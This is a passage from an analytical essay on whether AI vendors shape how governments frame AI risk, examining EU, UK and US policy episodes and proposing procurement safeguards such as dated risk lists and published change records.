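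Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but cited less than every other group except private individuals. For a comment of typical length, the statistical model predicts about four citations from a business, nearly seven from a trade association, and between eight and ten from a government body, a university or a civil society group. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

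Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. A company that wanted to capture an agency with information would presumably fill its comments with technical material, and businesses did the opposite. Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, as an earlier study had found for food companies. About half of the business comments cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

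Tran and colleagues found that 40% of the research universities cited was their own, against 16% for businesses. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses stand out instead for how much of their own cited research had not yet been through peer review (64%).

The study is a weaker test of information capture than it appears. Wagner's account of information capture is partly about volume, but the study compares comments of equal length, which removes any advantage companies get by writing more. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources. Tran and colleagues also excluded all but the first attachment to each comment. Most of the excluded attachments were duplicates or supporting material, but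 the supporting material included research papers, which officials would have had to read. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations.

Counting citations also misses framing. A vendor can define a wrong answer as the user's mistake without citing anything. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, and many of the dockets have not produced a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. An agency's reply to a comment is also weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

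Above all, a docket contains only what commenters were willing to make public. Vendors may have met the agency staff who wrote the questions before anyone could comment on them. If AI follows the pattern of banking and air pollution rules, the most important contacts happen before the public comments. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

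### What policy experts noticed earlier

Experts interviewed about companies' influence on AI policy most often named agenda-setting, which means influence over what officials discuss and in what terms. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13. Only one included a mention of information overload, the channel closest to what Tran and colleagues later looked for in comments.

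The interviewees' examples cover every part of how risk is framed. A British expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers about which harms matter most. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images and text as the main measure of ethics. The same researcher said that when asked about police or military uses, companies deny responsibility, saying the problem "has nothing to do with us". Several interviewees worried that companies' voluntary commitments would become the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staff member said that companies like to argue about technical details, where "it feels like you're just losing".

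These are opinions, and Wei and colleagues' interview method may have influenced them. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so some may have picked mechanisms they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. The researchers also contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and many of the experts compete with companies for officials' attention. Even so, most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against that conclusion. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. Like Birhane and colleagues with their news articles, the experts could see the industry's arguments circulating, but they had no record of what officials thought before hearing them.

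### What American state committees heard

Official reports show which risks policymakers chose to write about after consultations. Many American states have set up committees to study AI and recommend policies. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 states that had published one. In each of nine areas, such as health and education, a report scored zero if it ignored the benefits of AI, one if it mentioned them briefly and two if it discussed them properly. The paper scored coverage of risks in the same way.

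The reports covered benefits more than risks. For AI in government services, they scored 30 of 36 possible points on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, they scored 23 on benefits and 17 on risks. No report mentioned any risk of AI in agriculture.

Industry also played a large part in the committees' work. New Jersey's committee listed 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry (Microsoft among them), 11 academics and three representatives of civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry, followed by government and academics, appears to have played a more central role than other groups in most states. Few panels included labour organisations or community groups.

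The particular risks in the reports don't fit well with the idea that companies persuaded the committees to play down the risks. Migineishvili and colleagues compared those risks with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research.

| Risk | Share of research documents that mention it | Share of state reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
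| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The study's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but its table gives 16%. The table must be closer to the correct figure, because three of the 18 reports would be 16.7% and two would be 11.1%.

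The largest AI developers talk a lot about weapons and loss of control. A committee that took its list of harms from them would probably have included those dangers, but none of the 18 reports mentioned an AI pursuing its own goals. Half of the reports raised unequal performance across groups, which is awkward for vendors. However, the committees also included startups and other firms that use AI without building the most advanced models, and these firms had less reason to bring up catastrophe.

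The remedies look more like vendors' own. Better AI literacy for students, workers and the public was one of the most common recommendations, and it fits the view that the way to deal with a chatbot's wrong answers is to train its users. But governments worried about jobs have their own reasons to want training, and several committees existed largely to prepare workers for AI.

Competition between states could explain the emphasis on benefits even if vendors had no influence. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a reason for the committee's work, and Arkansas wanted to remain "at the forefront of AI innovation". Migineishvili and colleagues took these motives from the committees' stated missions and goals, so some governors and legislators probably had growth in mind before any company spoke. New Jersey's committee argued that expanding the state's use of AI would become harder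 the longer it waited.

Comparing committees that heard mostly from industry with committees that didn't would help separate the two explanations, but the study gives a full count of participants only for New Jersey. Its benchmark is a repository of documents chosen because they catalogue risks, so almost any government report would look incomplete beside it, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. One of them works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit with its own views on which risks governments neglect.

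### OpenAI and the high-risk category

Four episodes allow a closer comparison of what vendors wanted with what governments wrote. Each can be checked against the three tests for adoption: whether the vendor held the framing first, whether officials might have reached it anyway, and whether they had independent grounds for it.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to officials of the European Commission and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. TIME magazine published the paper in June 2023. The EU was working on the AI Act when OpenAI sent it, and the act places its strictest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI opposed a proposed change that would have brought generative systems into that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though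 it granted that someone could use it for high-risk purposes. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Microsoft and Google had already argued that the heaviest burden should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems.

The argument is about who should have to meet the strict requirements. If a city's housing benefit chatbot runs on GPT-3, the city or the company that built the chatbot would have to meet them, and OpenAI would not.

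In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version of the Act that did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It set more limited requirements for the makers of "foundation models", large models on which others build products. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* counts this as a success for OpenAI, which it says had encouraged the separate category. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper, said that OpenAI "got what they asked for", according to the International Business Times. The June text was Parliament's position for further negotiations, though some reports called it final. The law that followed in 2024 also treats general-purpose models separately, with extra duties for the most powerful ones.

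OpenAI held its view before Parliament voted, but that is weak evidence that officials adopted it from OpenAI, because the Commission had a similar view first. The Commission's original draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for, so OpenAI was partly asking officials to keep their own approach. After the success of ChatGPT drew attention to foundation models, Parliament also added duties for them that the 2021 draft lacked. Overall, the Act moved towards more regulation of companies like OpenAI, though the rules were lighter than those they had feared.

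Independent evidence can support OpenAI's claim that GPT-3's risks depend heavily on its use, but it doesn't settle who should prevent harm. A city can add warnings and human checks to its chatbot, but it can't retrain the underlying model.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI said that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers in the EU" and had commented on the draft from its experience of deploying such systems safely. If so, officials began the exchange, and it looks more like an attempt by them to learn than a lobbying campaign. An unnamed source quoted by the International Business Times complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

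Some European governments also had their own reason to go easy on model developers, since they hoped to have successful ones at home. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the Act that would benefit the company. A government that wanted Mistral to catch up with American rivals could have favoured lighter duties even if its officials had never read OpenAI's paper.

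### The EU code of practice

The AI Act left many details of the duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice, completed in July 2025. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes a drafting process that began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia. Independent experts chaired the four working groups and wrote the text. They published several drafts, so outsiders can see when the treatment of each risk changed.

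One of the code's main purposes was to specify which "systemic" risks the makers of the most powerful models must assess. From the first draft, it had a main list of risks and a second list. The third draft, of March 2025, changed the second list's label from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Discrimination was on the optional list, although the AI Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it explains systemic risk, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), writing that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary "was never the intention" of their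 agreement.

The final code names four systemic risks that companies must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. Apart from manipulation, the largest developers' own safety frameworks list much the same risks.

Companies did press for a weaker code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the quotation is Meta's. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Meta attacked the second draft, and the third, in March, made rights risks optional. But a general complaint about overreach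 doesn't show that Meta asked for that change, and the late access that Nemitz and Oueslati described in June came after the third draft.

The first test supports the claim that the code adopted the vendors' view of risk, because Anthropic published its framework on dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the drafting began. But many researchers also held this view. More than half of the documents in the AI Risk Repository discuss cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so the experts who wrote the code could have taken these concerns from their own field.

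The drafters might also have based their list on the Act's wording, which links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. If a risk must come from such capabilities, weapons fit more easily than discrimination, which much simpler models can also cause. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers this interpretation too narrow. The drafters presented the third draft mainly as an effort to streamline and clarify the code, and a shorter compulsory list would also help with that.

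According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters said they moved fundamental rights because general-purpose AI has many later uses that its developers don't directly know about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. This reasoning is very close to OpenAI's argument of 2022. It is partly right, because a developer can't foresee every use. But if a model gives worse answers in Turkish than in German, every city chatbot built on it starts with that flaw, and the developer is in the best position to measure it.

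The two changes could also cause problems in combination. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that, under the third draft, developers could argue that they don't have to tell companies building on their models about optional risks the developers hadn't selected. A company could then be responsible for a risk without being able to get the information it needs to manage it.

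Of the four episodes, this one comes closest to adoption of the vendors' framing. The official list narrowed towards the one vendors use, although lawmakers said they had agreed something else, and the reason given matched an argument vendors had made for years. It is unknown what the drafters thought before they heard that argument. Outside pressure also won back some provisions. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final code, while companies had "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Benifei and four other members of Parliament also accused the Commission of allowing the last-minute removal of public transparency provisions and the weakening of risk assessment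 provisions.

### Britain's change of mind on copyright

The British government started closer to the industry's view and then moved away from it. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on whether AI developers should be free to train models on copyright works without permission. The four options were to leave the law as it was, require a licence in every case, allow a broad exception for data mining, or allow an exception that rights holders could opt out of, with more transparency. The government preferred the last option.

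The choice depended on whether ministers worried more about artists and writers going unpaid or about AI companies going elsewhere. According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, the original judgement was that existing law failed to provide enough control, transparency and access, and that the current rules were "potentially limiting growth". The concern about growth resembles the industry's framing of regulation as the risk. But the government did not give developers everything they wanted. Many would have liked an exception without an opt-out, and some people in AI and research complained that the preferred option would be stricter than the rules in other countries.

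The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Only 3% backed the government's preferred option, an opt-out copyright exemption for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). That share doesn't measure public opinion, because most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many used or adapted template letters. But opponents also had support in Parliament. After a long dispute between the two Houses, the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

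In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped their preference, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in the AI sector and abroad. According to the report, it is uncertain whether reform would bring significant AI investment to the UK and how much the country would gain from it.

These admissions matter for the test of independent grounds, because if the government could not establish in 2026 that reform would attract investment, it probably had no firm evidence of this in 2024 either. But this doesn't show that the belief came from vendors. The government announced its preference before anyone responded to the consultation, so any vendor influence on that preference must have come earlier and would not be visible in the responses.

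Competition between countries explains the preference at least as well. The report notes that the United States, the EU and Japan allow, or are argued to allow, training on publicly available works without a licence under certain conditions, and it predicts that this will encourage developers to build models there. A government that wanted some of that business could have taken the idea of an exception with an opt-out from the EU, which already had something similar. Vendors made the same point about competition, but ministers may not have needed to hear it from them.

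Companies got closer to what they wanted on transparency, a less prominent question. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material, and the creative industries strongly supported compulsory standards. Technology companies supported transparency but wanted high-level commitments led by industry. The government proposed to develop best practice with industry and experts and consider legislation later, which is nearer to the companies' position. But it chose to wait on nearly everything, including licensing, where many in the creative sector also opposed legislation. Waiting does developers little harm if they already train their models abroad, as the government expects most of them to do.

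### Anthropic's draft bill

In the fourth case, a vendor wrote the legal text. Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented its Advanced AI Framework, a public proposal from June, and that it had been advocating those ideas to lawmakers since then (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The bill and the framework differ in important ways.

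| Question | What Anthropic said in June | What the draft bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| When may the government block a model? | When it poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Who tests the models? | Independent testers, by law | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and whom the developers may pay |
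| What happens to state AI laws? | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the June framework, and Reuters reported the position on state laws in a story that the Miami Herald carried. Some differences are natural because a bill has to be more specific than a policy paper. But "imminent" is a stricter standard than "significant", and the draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model.

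Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is weaker because it has no standards or licences for evaluators and makes a dangerous model much harder to block. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

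In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Four months later, critics accused it of proposing rules too weak. Both criticisms could be fair, since the company could gain both from rules that burden smaller rivals and from limits on what officials can do to it. But they also show how easily people can read self-interest into whatever a company proposes.

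Hashim thinks Anthropic's own experience explains this. After the Department of Defense cut Anthropic off, the company had reason to fear a hostile government, and a requirement to convince a judge would protect it from officials who wanted to punish it. Anthropic's motive need not be only self-interest, because a government that can block any model at will can do so for bad reasons. But the requirement means the bill guards against abuse of power by officials as well as the risk from the models, and a lawmaker could accept the text without noticing that choice.

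Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Anthropic hasn't conceded the rest.

The three tests cannot be applied yet, because Congress has not passed a bill based on the draft. The main competing texts also originated separately. Obernolte and Trahan floated their draft in June, the month Anthropic published its framework. In September, people following the negotiations told Semafor that a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

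The leak gives researchers a vendor's complete, dated proposal, which they usually lack. Not every match with a later bill would point to Anthropic, because the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people mirror California's AI laws and a senator's staff could copy them from there. The instruction to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer is more distinctive, as is the rule that judges decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If those clauses appeared in a Senate bill, Anthropic would almost certainly have had them first. Researchers would still need the staff's earlier drafts and notes to tell whether senators had adopted Anthropic's view of the risk or had come to the same distrust of the executive branch on their own.

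## Which safeguards keep the information and limit the influence?

The safeguards in this section let buyers keep meeting vendors. A buyer could avoid vendors' influence by refusing to meet them, but it would then have to write its tender without knowing what the products can do or what they cost. The safeguards change what the buyer has written down before a meeting, whom else it hears from and what it has to explain afterwards. Each one hinders at least one of the ways a vendor's view of risk can get into a tender: selected facts, ready-made wording and measures, the first proposal, and trust built up through a relationship.

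| Stage | Safeguard | Route it obstructs | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | A dated list of risks, written with staff, users and affected people | First proposal, selected facts | Several days, and payment for people who aren't staff | Argued, with indirect support from experiments |
| During contact | The same written questions for every vendor, with proof for the answers and a note of each silence | Selected facts, relationships | Vendors' time, especially at small companies | Argued, though experiments show that people trust silence too much |
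| During contact | Evidence from rivals, former customers and independent testers | Selected facts, ready-made measures | Testers' fees | Trials on doctors found modest effects |
| After contact | A published record of meetings and of changes to the requirements | Ready-made wording, relationships | Staff time, and vendors who speak less freely | Argued; experiments suggest that disclosure alone does little |

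No published study appears to have tested any of these on public buyers of AI.

### A dated list before the first meeting

Before any vendor briefs it, the city lists what could go wrong with a chatbot and gives each risk a measure, a responsible party and a remedy. IT staff can't do this alone. A housing benefit caseworker knows the consequences of a missed deadline, call centre staff know which questions confuse people, and a resident who has been through an appeal knows what evidence the city asked for. Open Contracting Partnership's *Planning and procurement strategy tips* advises buyers to consult their own experts, employees and trade unions, suppliers, and the public, but it doesn't advise consulting anyone before the suppliers. The risk row in its purchasing strategy template covers only "implementation risks". A city could list late delivery and budget overruns there without mentioning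 the risk that a resident loses a benefit.

The reason for writing first is anchoring, which a warning may not prevent. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the population of the United States. Each question came with a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or read a vague caution like those in banks' small print. The students' answers leaned strongly towards the suggested figures, and it made no significant difference which warning they had read.

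Every student got some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether a warning is better than none. It also didn't test whether writing down an answer first would have helped. But it suggests that telling officials to be sceptical of vendors is a weak safeguard by itself.

The list also helps the city notice what vendors leave out. Some cities will write their list late because a department has already been using a free pilot for months. They should still write it and note which vendors they had already spoken to.

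Dating the list is easy, and it saves relying on officials' memories later. The city can email the list to its auditor or attach it to the notice that UK buyers generally have to publish about their market engagement.

### The same questions for every vendor

The city then turns its list into questions and sends them in writing to every vendor before any demonstration. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* lists far more questions than one purchase needs. Two are especially useful for a chatbot: what happens when the system gives an inaccurate answer, and whether simpler software that follows fixed rules could do the job. Chatbot vendors have little reason to bring up the second.

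Vendors should give the evidence for each answer and name whoever produced it. Open Contracting Partnership's cheat sheet, *Best practices in AI procurement*, advises buyers to ask for data from real use instead of benchmarks from controlled settings, and to ask to see the product working in an agency like their own. It also advises them to set and weight their scoring criteria before reading any proposals. This advice comes from practitioners, and the cheat sheet cites no tests of it. A city can also give all the vendors the same fifty questions from its call centre's complaints file and mark the answers itself.

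A city should also record which questions vendors don't answer. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". One city buys too rarely to get the repeated feedback that taught people scepticism in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, but a hundred cities could get it if they kept a shared file of the questions each vendor had declined and what buyers later found out.

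A blank in such a file would be unfair to vendors that build on another firm's model and can't answer every question. The record therefore needs to show whether a vendor refused to answer, didn't know, or was never asked.

Pilots need safeguards too. The cheat sheet recommends a paid trial before full deployment, and suggests asking any vendor that offers a free trial what it usually charges for one. Paying for a pilot won't stop staff from getting used to one product, but the city can write the test questions beforehand and schedule the pilot to end on a set date unless someone decides to extend it.

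### Hearing from people who aren't selling

A city needs independent testers or former customers to tell it about faults that all the products share. Vendors recommend their happiest customers as references, so the city should find others itself, for example by searching published contracts for ones that a buyer ended early.

It matters when the city hears from an independent tester. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises an experiment in which people took a single piece of advice from a conflicted adviser more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when a second adviser had no conflict, but only if they knew which adviser was which, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived at the same time. A tester's report that comes a month after the vendors' briefings may therefore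 do little good, so the city should schedule the tester in the same week. The city can't do much to make the vendors' bias clear, because a vendor who describes wrong answers as a training problem doesn't sound biased.

Medicine has the best evidence on independent briefings. In academic detailing, a pharmacist, nurse or doctor with no commercial interest visits prescribers to discuss the evidence. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* reviews 118 studies published from 2007 to 2022. In 25 of the 36 studies that the reviewers judged least likely to be biased, at least one prescribing habit changed significantly in the intended direction. The median change in the share of patients on the targeted drug was 4.0 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3. A 2007 review of 69 trials found a median of around five points.

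Briefings worked more often when the visitor met doctors one at a time (20 of 29 results were significant) than in other formats (16 of 38). They also worked more often when combined with another measure, such as figures on the doctor's own prescribing (26 of 38), than when used alone (10 of 29). These comparisons are between different studies, so the combined programmes may also have been better in other ways. At least one of the reviewers is affiliated with Alosa Health, a nonprofit that runs such briefings.

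One trial in the review comes close to testing independent advice against a sales campaign. It took place in 14 American medical practices and concerned sleeping pills that companies were marketing heavily. Some practices got computer alerts when a doctor prescribed one of these drugs, others got the alerts and a 45-minute group session led by an experienced doctor, and the rest carried on as usual. With both measures, the heavily marketed drugs' share of prescriptions was 26% lower than under usual care. Alerts alone gave similar results, so the session had little detectable added effect. For a city, this suggests that a prompt at the moment of decision might do as much as a briefing. The tender template could include the question "Can a resident get a copy of what the chatbot told them?"

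The analogy has limits because a tender or a rule is closer to a policy than to a prescription. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results of non-commercial randomised clinical trials to healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, found with moderate certainty that outreach may change what clinicians do, but no evidence that it can change policy. There is also so little independent evidence on chatbots that a briefer might have mostly questions to offer.

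### Sharing the cost

Few cities can afford their own tester. Outreach visits to clinicians are also very costly, according to *Professional medical education approaches*, and may be biased if their funders have conflicts of interest. Cities could share the cost of testing. If an audit of a widely used chatbot costs £40,000, forty cities could each pay £1,000. The audit could cover faults in the underlying model, such as worse answers in some languages, while each city tested the chatbot on its own parking and benefit rules. Vendors shouldn't choose the auditor, even if they pay part of the bill.

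The GovAI Coalition, the American group behind the AI FactSheet, is the closest thing to shared expertise so far. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that it could help governments share their experiences as customers. They also advise it not to base its quality certification only on what vendors write in the FactSheet. Both ideas are sensible, but neither has been tested for its effect on tenders.

Shared expertise has a drawback. More than 50 vendors take part in the coalition's activities, and some of its regular meetings bring vendors and buyers together. That is a good way to get information, but if vendors persuade the coalition to leave something out of a shared template, the omission can affect hundreds of cities instead of one. A pool of buyers therefore needs its own dated list and record of changes at least as much as a single city does.

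Residents' groups are in a different position, because most can't spare anyone for the meetings. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for work on AI, more technical expertise in civil society and government, and better access to policymaking for civil society groups. They base these recommendations on their 17 interviews and on research about capture, but have not tested them. Citizens' letters on the Volcker Rule gave regulators almost no help with definitions, which suggests that funding should cover technical advice as well as bus fares to meetings. Two weeks with a technical adviser would let a group propose a measure of its own.

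A foundation or a separate public fund would be a better source of that money than vendors or the city, because a group may go easy on whoever funds it. Residents' groups have their own framings too, so the city should ask them for evidence just as it asks vendors.

### The change record

After the meetings, the city publishes a list of whom it met and a record of every change to its list of risks. The record includes who proposed each change and any independent evidence for it. Suppose the city listed 12 risks in March. In April it met three vendors, an independent tester, and officials from another city that had used a chatbot and stopped using it. By June the city had left seven risks unchanged, reworded two, dropped three and added one, for a total of ten.

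| Change | Proposed by | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded: "wrong answers" became "wrong answers about deadlines or money" | The tester | Yes: last year's complaints, most of which concerned one or the other |
| Reworded: "residents lose money because of a wrong answer" became "residents do not check answers before acting" | All three vendors | None |
| Dropped: worse answers in Polish than in English | Vendor B | Yes: the tester put 200 questions to the system in both languages and found no difference |
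| Dropped: breakdowns at busy times | Vendor A | Yes: the other city's logs from its busiest week |
| Dropped: no saved record of what the chatbot told a resident | All three vendors | None: the vendors mentioned storage costs and privacy |
| Added: the model changes without notice, and so do the answers | Vendor C | Yes: the other city saw answers change after an update |

The right-hand columns are more useful than the totals, which mean little because a list can shrink from 12 to 10 for good or bad reasons. Vendors proposed five of the six changes, and three of those five have independent support. The city learned of those three from vendors, and it would be foolish to reject them for that reason. Vendor C had a commercial motive for its suggestion, since it runs its model on the customer's own servers, but the other city's experience confirmed the problem.

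All three vendors wanted the two changes without support, and both changes move responsibility for a wrong answer towards the resident. The first redefines the harm as the resident's failure to check, and the second removes the evidence the resident would need to complain. The city should restore the original wording of each unless it finds its own reason for the change. Privacy could be a reason to keep no record, but the city should ask its data protection officer, who may well suggest deleting the records after a year instead.

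The record covers two of the three tests for adoption. It shows which view came first and whether the city had independent grounds for changing its mind, but it can't show whether the city would have made the same change without the vendors.

The record will also miss any risk that nobody listed or raised. The city could keep all its wording but halve the weight accuracy gets in the scoring, so the record should cover measures and weights too. Officials may credit themselves with a vendor's idea, which is one reason to keep the slides and notes from each meeting. An independent test also depends on its questions. If the Polish questions were all about opening hours, the city dropped that risk too soon.

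A regulator could do the same by publishing its list as an advance notice and attaching the change record to the proposed rule. Researchers then wouldn't have to reconstruct the agency's changes from old notices and telephone calls, as Yackee's team did.

### Why a register of meetings is not enough

Governments often respond to worries about influence by requiring disclosure, but laboratory experiments show that this can backfire. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. The dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

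The 147 students worked with six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their guess was to the jar's value. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was too high, and in half of those cases a note in large type under the advice disclosed this to the guesser.

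| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their advice by another $4. Guessers trusted it less, but the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect, and that they may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. With disclosure, guessers earned less per round ($1.25 against $1.59) and advisers earned more ($1.86 against $1.50), though both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

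The table shows a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. People tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied widely. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which people judge more accurately. Advice averaged about $204,000 when advisers and guessers had matching incentives, $236,137 with a hidden conflict and $255,394 with a disclosed one. Guessers again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

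Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice games, one with more than twice the expected value of the other. Some advisers would get a prize only if the person chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended the worse game, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser didn't disclose the prize, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they didn't want to seem unhelpful or to imply that the adviser was corrupt. Fewer followed the advice when they had time to think or could decide in private. An official can apply this finding by never agreeing to a requirement while the vendor is in the room.

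In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when people got feedback on past advice, when they could punish bad advisers, and when advisers had a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these studies made it unrealistically obvious that an adviser was lying, whereas most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection fits AI vendors, since few of them tell outright lies about risk. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring when all the competitors share the same fault.

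Disclosure seems to work best when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When all the advisers had a conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising their advice from 29 dots too high to 92. When advisers could choose between a conflicted payment and one that rewarded accuracy, 63% took the conflicted payment without disclosure and 33% took it with disclosure. Average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8. In a further version, advisers could decline to disclose their payment, but the other person would learn that they had declined. Only 23% took the conflicted payment, against 39% when nothing was disclosed. This gives some support for recording when vendors decline to disclose something.

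A transparency register, a public list of officials' meetings with companies, differs from these experiments because it informs outsiders rather than the person getting the advice. But the results suggest that recording a meeting gives the official no new reason for doubt, because a vendor can't avoid wanting to sell its product and every official already knows that it does. The record may also leave both sides feeling that they have dealt with the problem.

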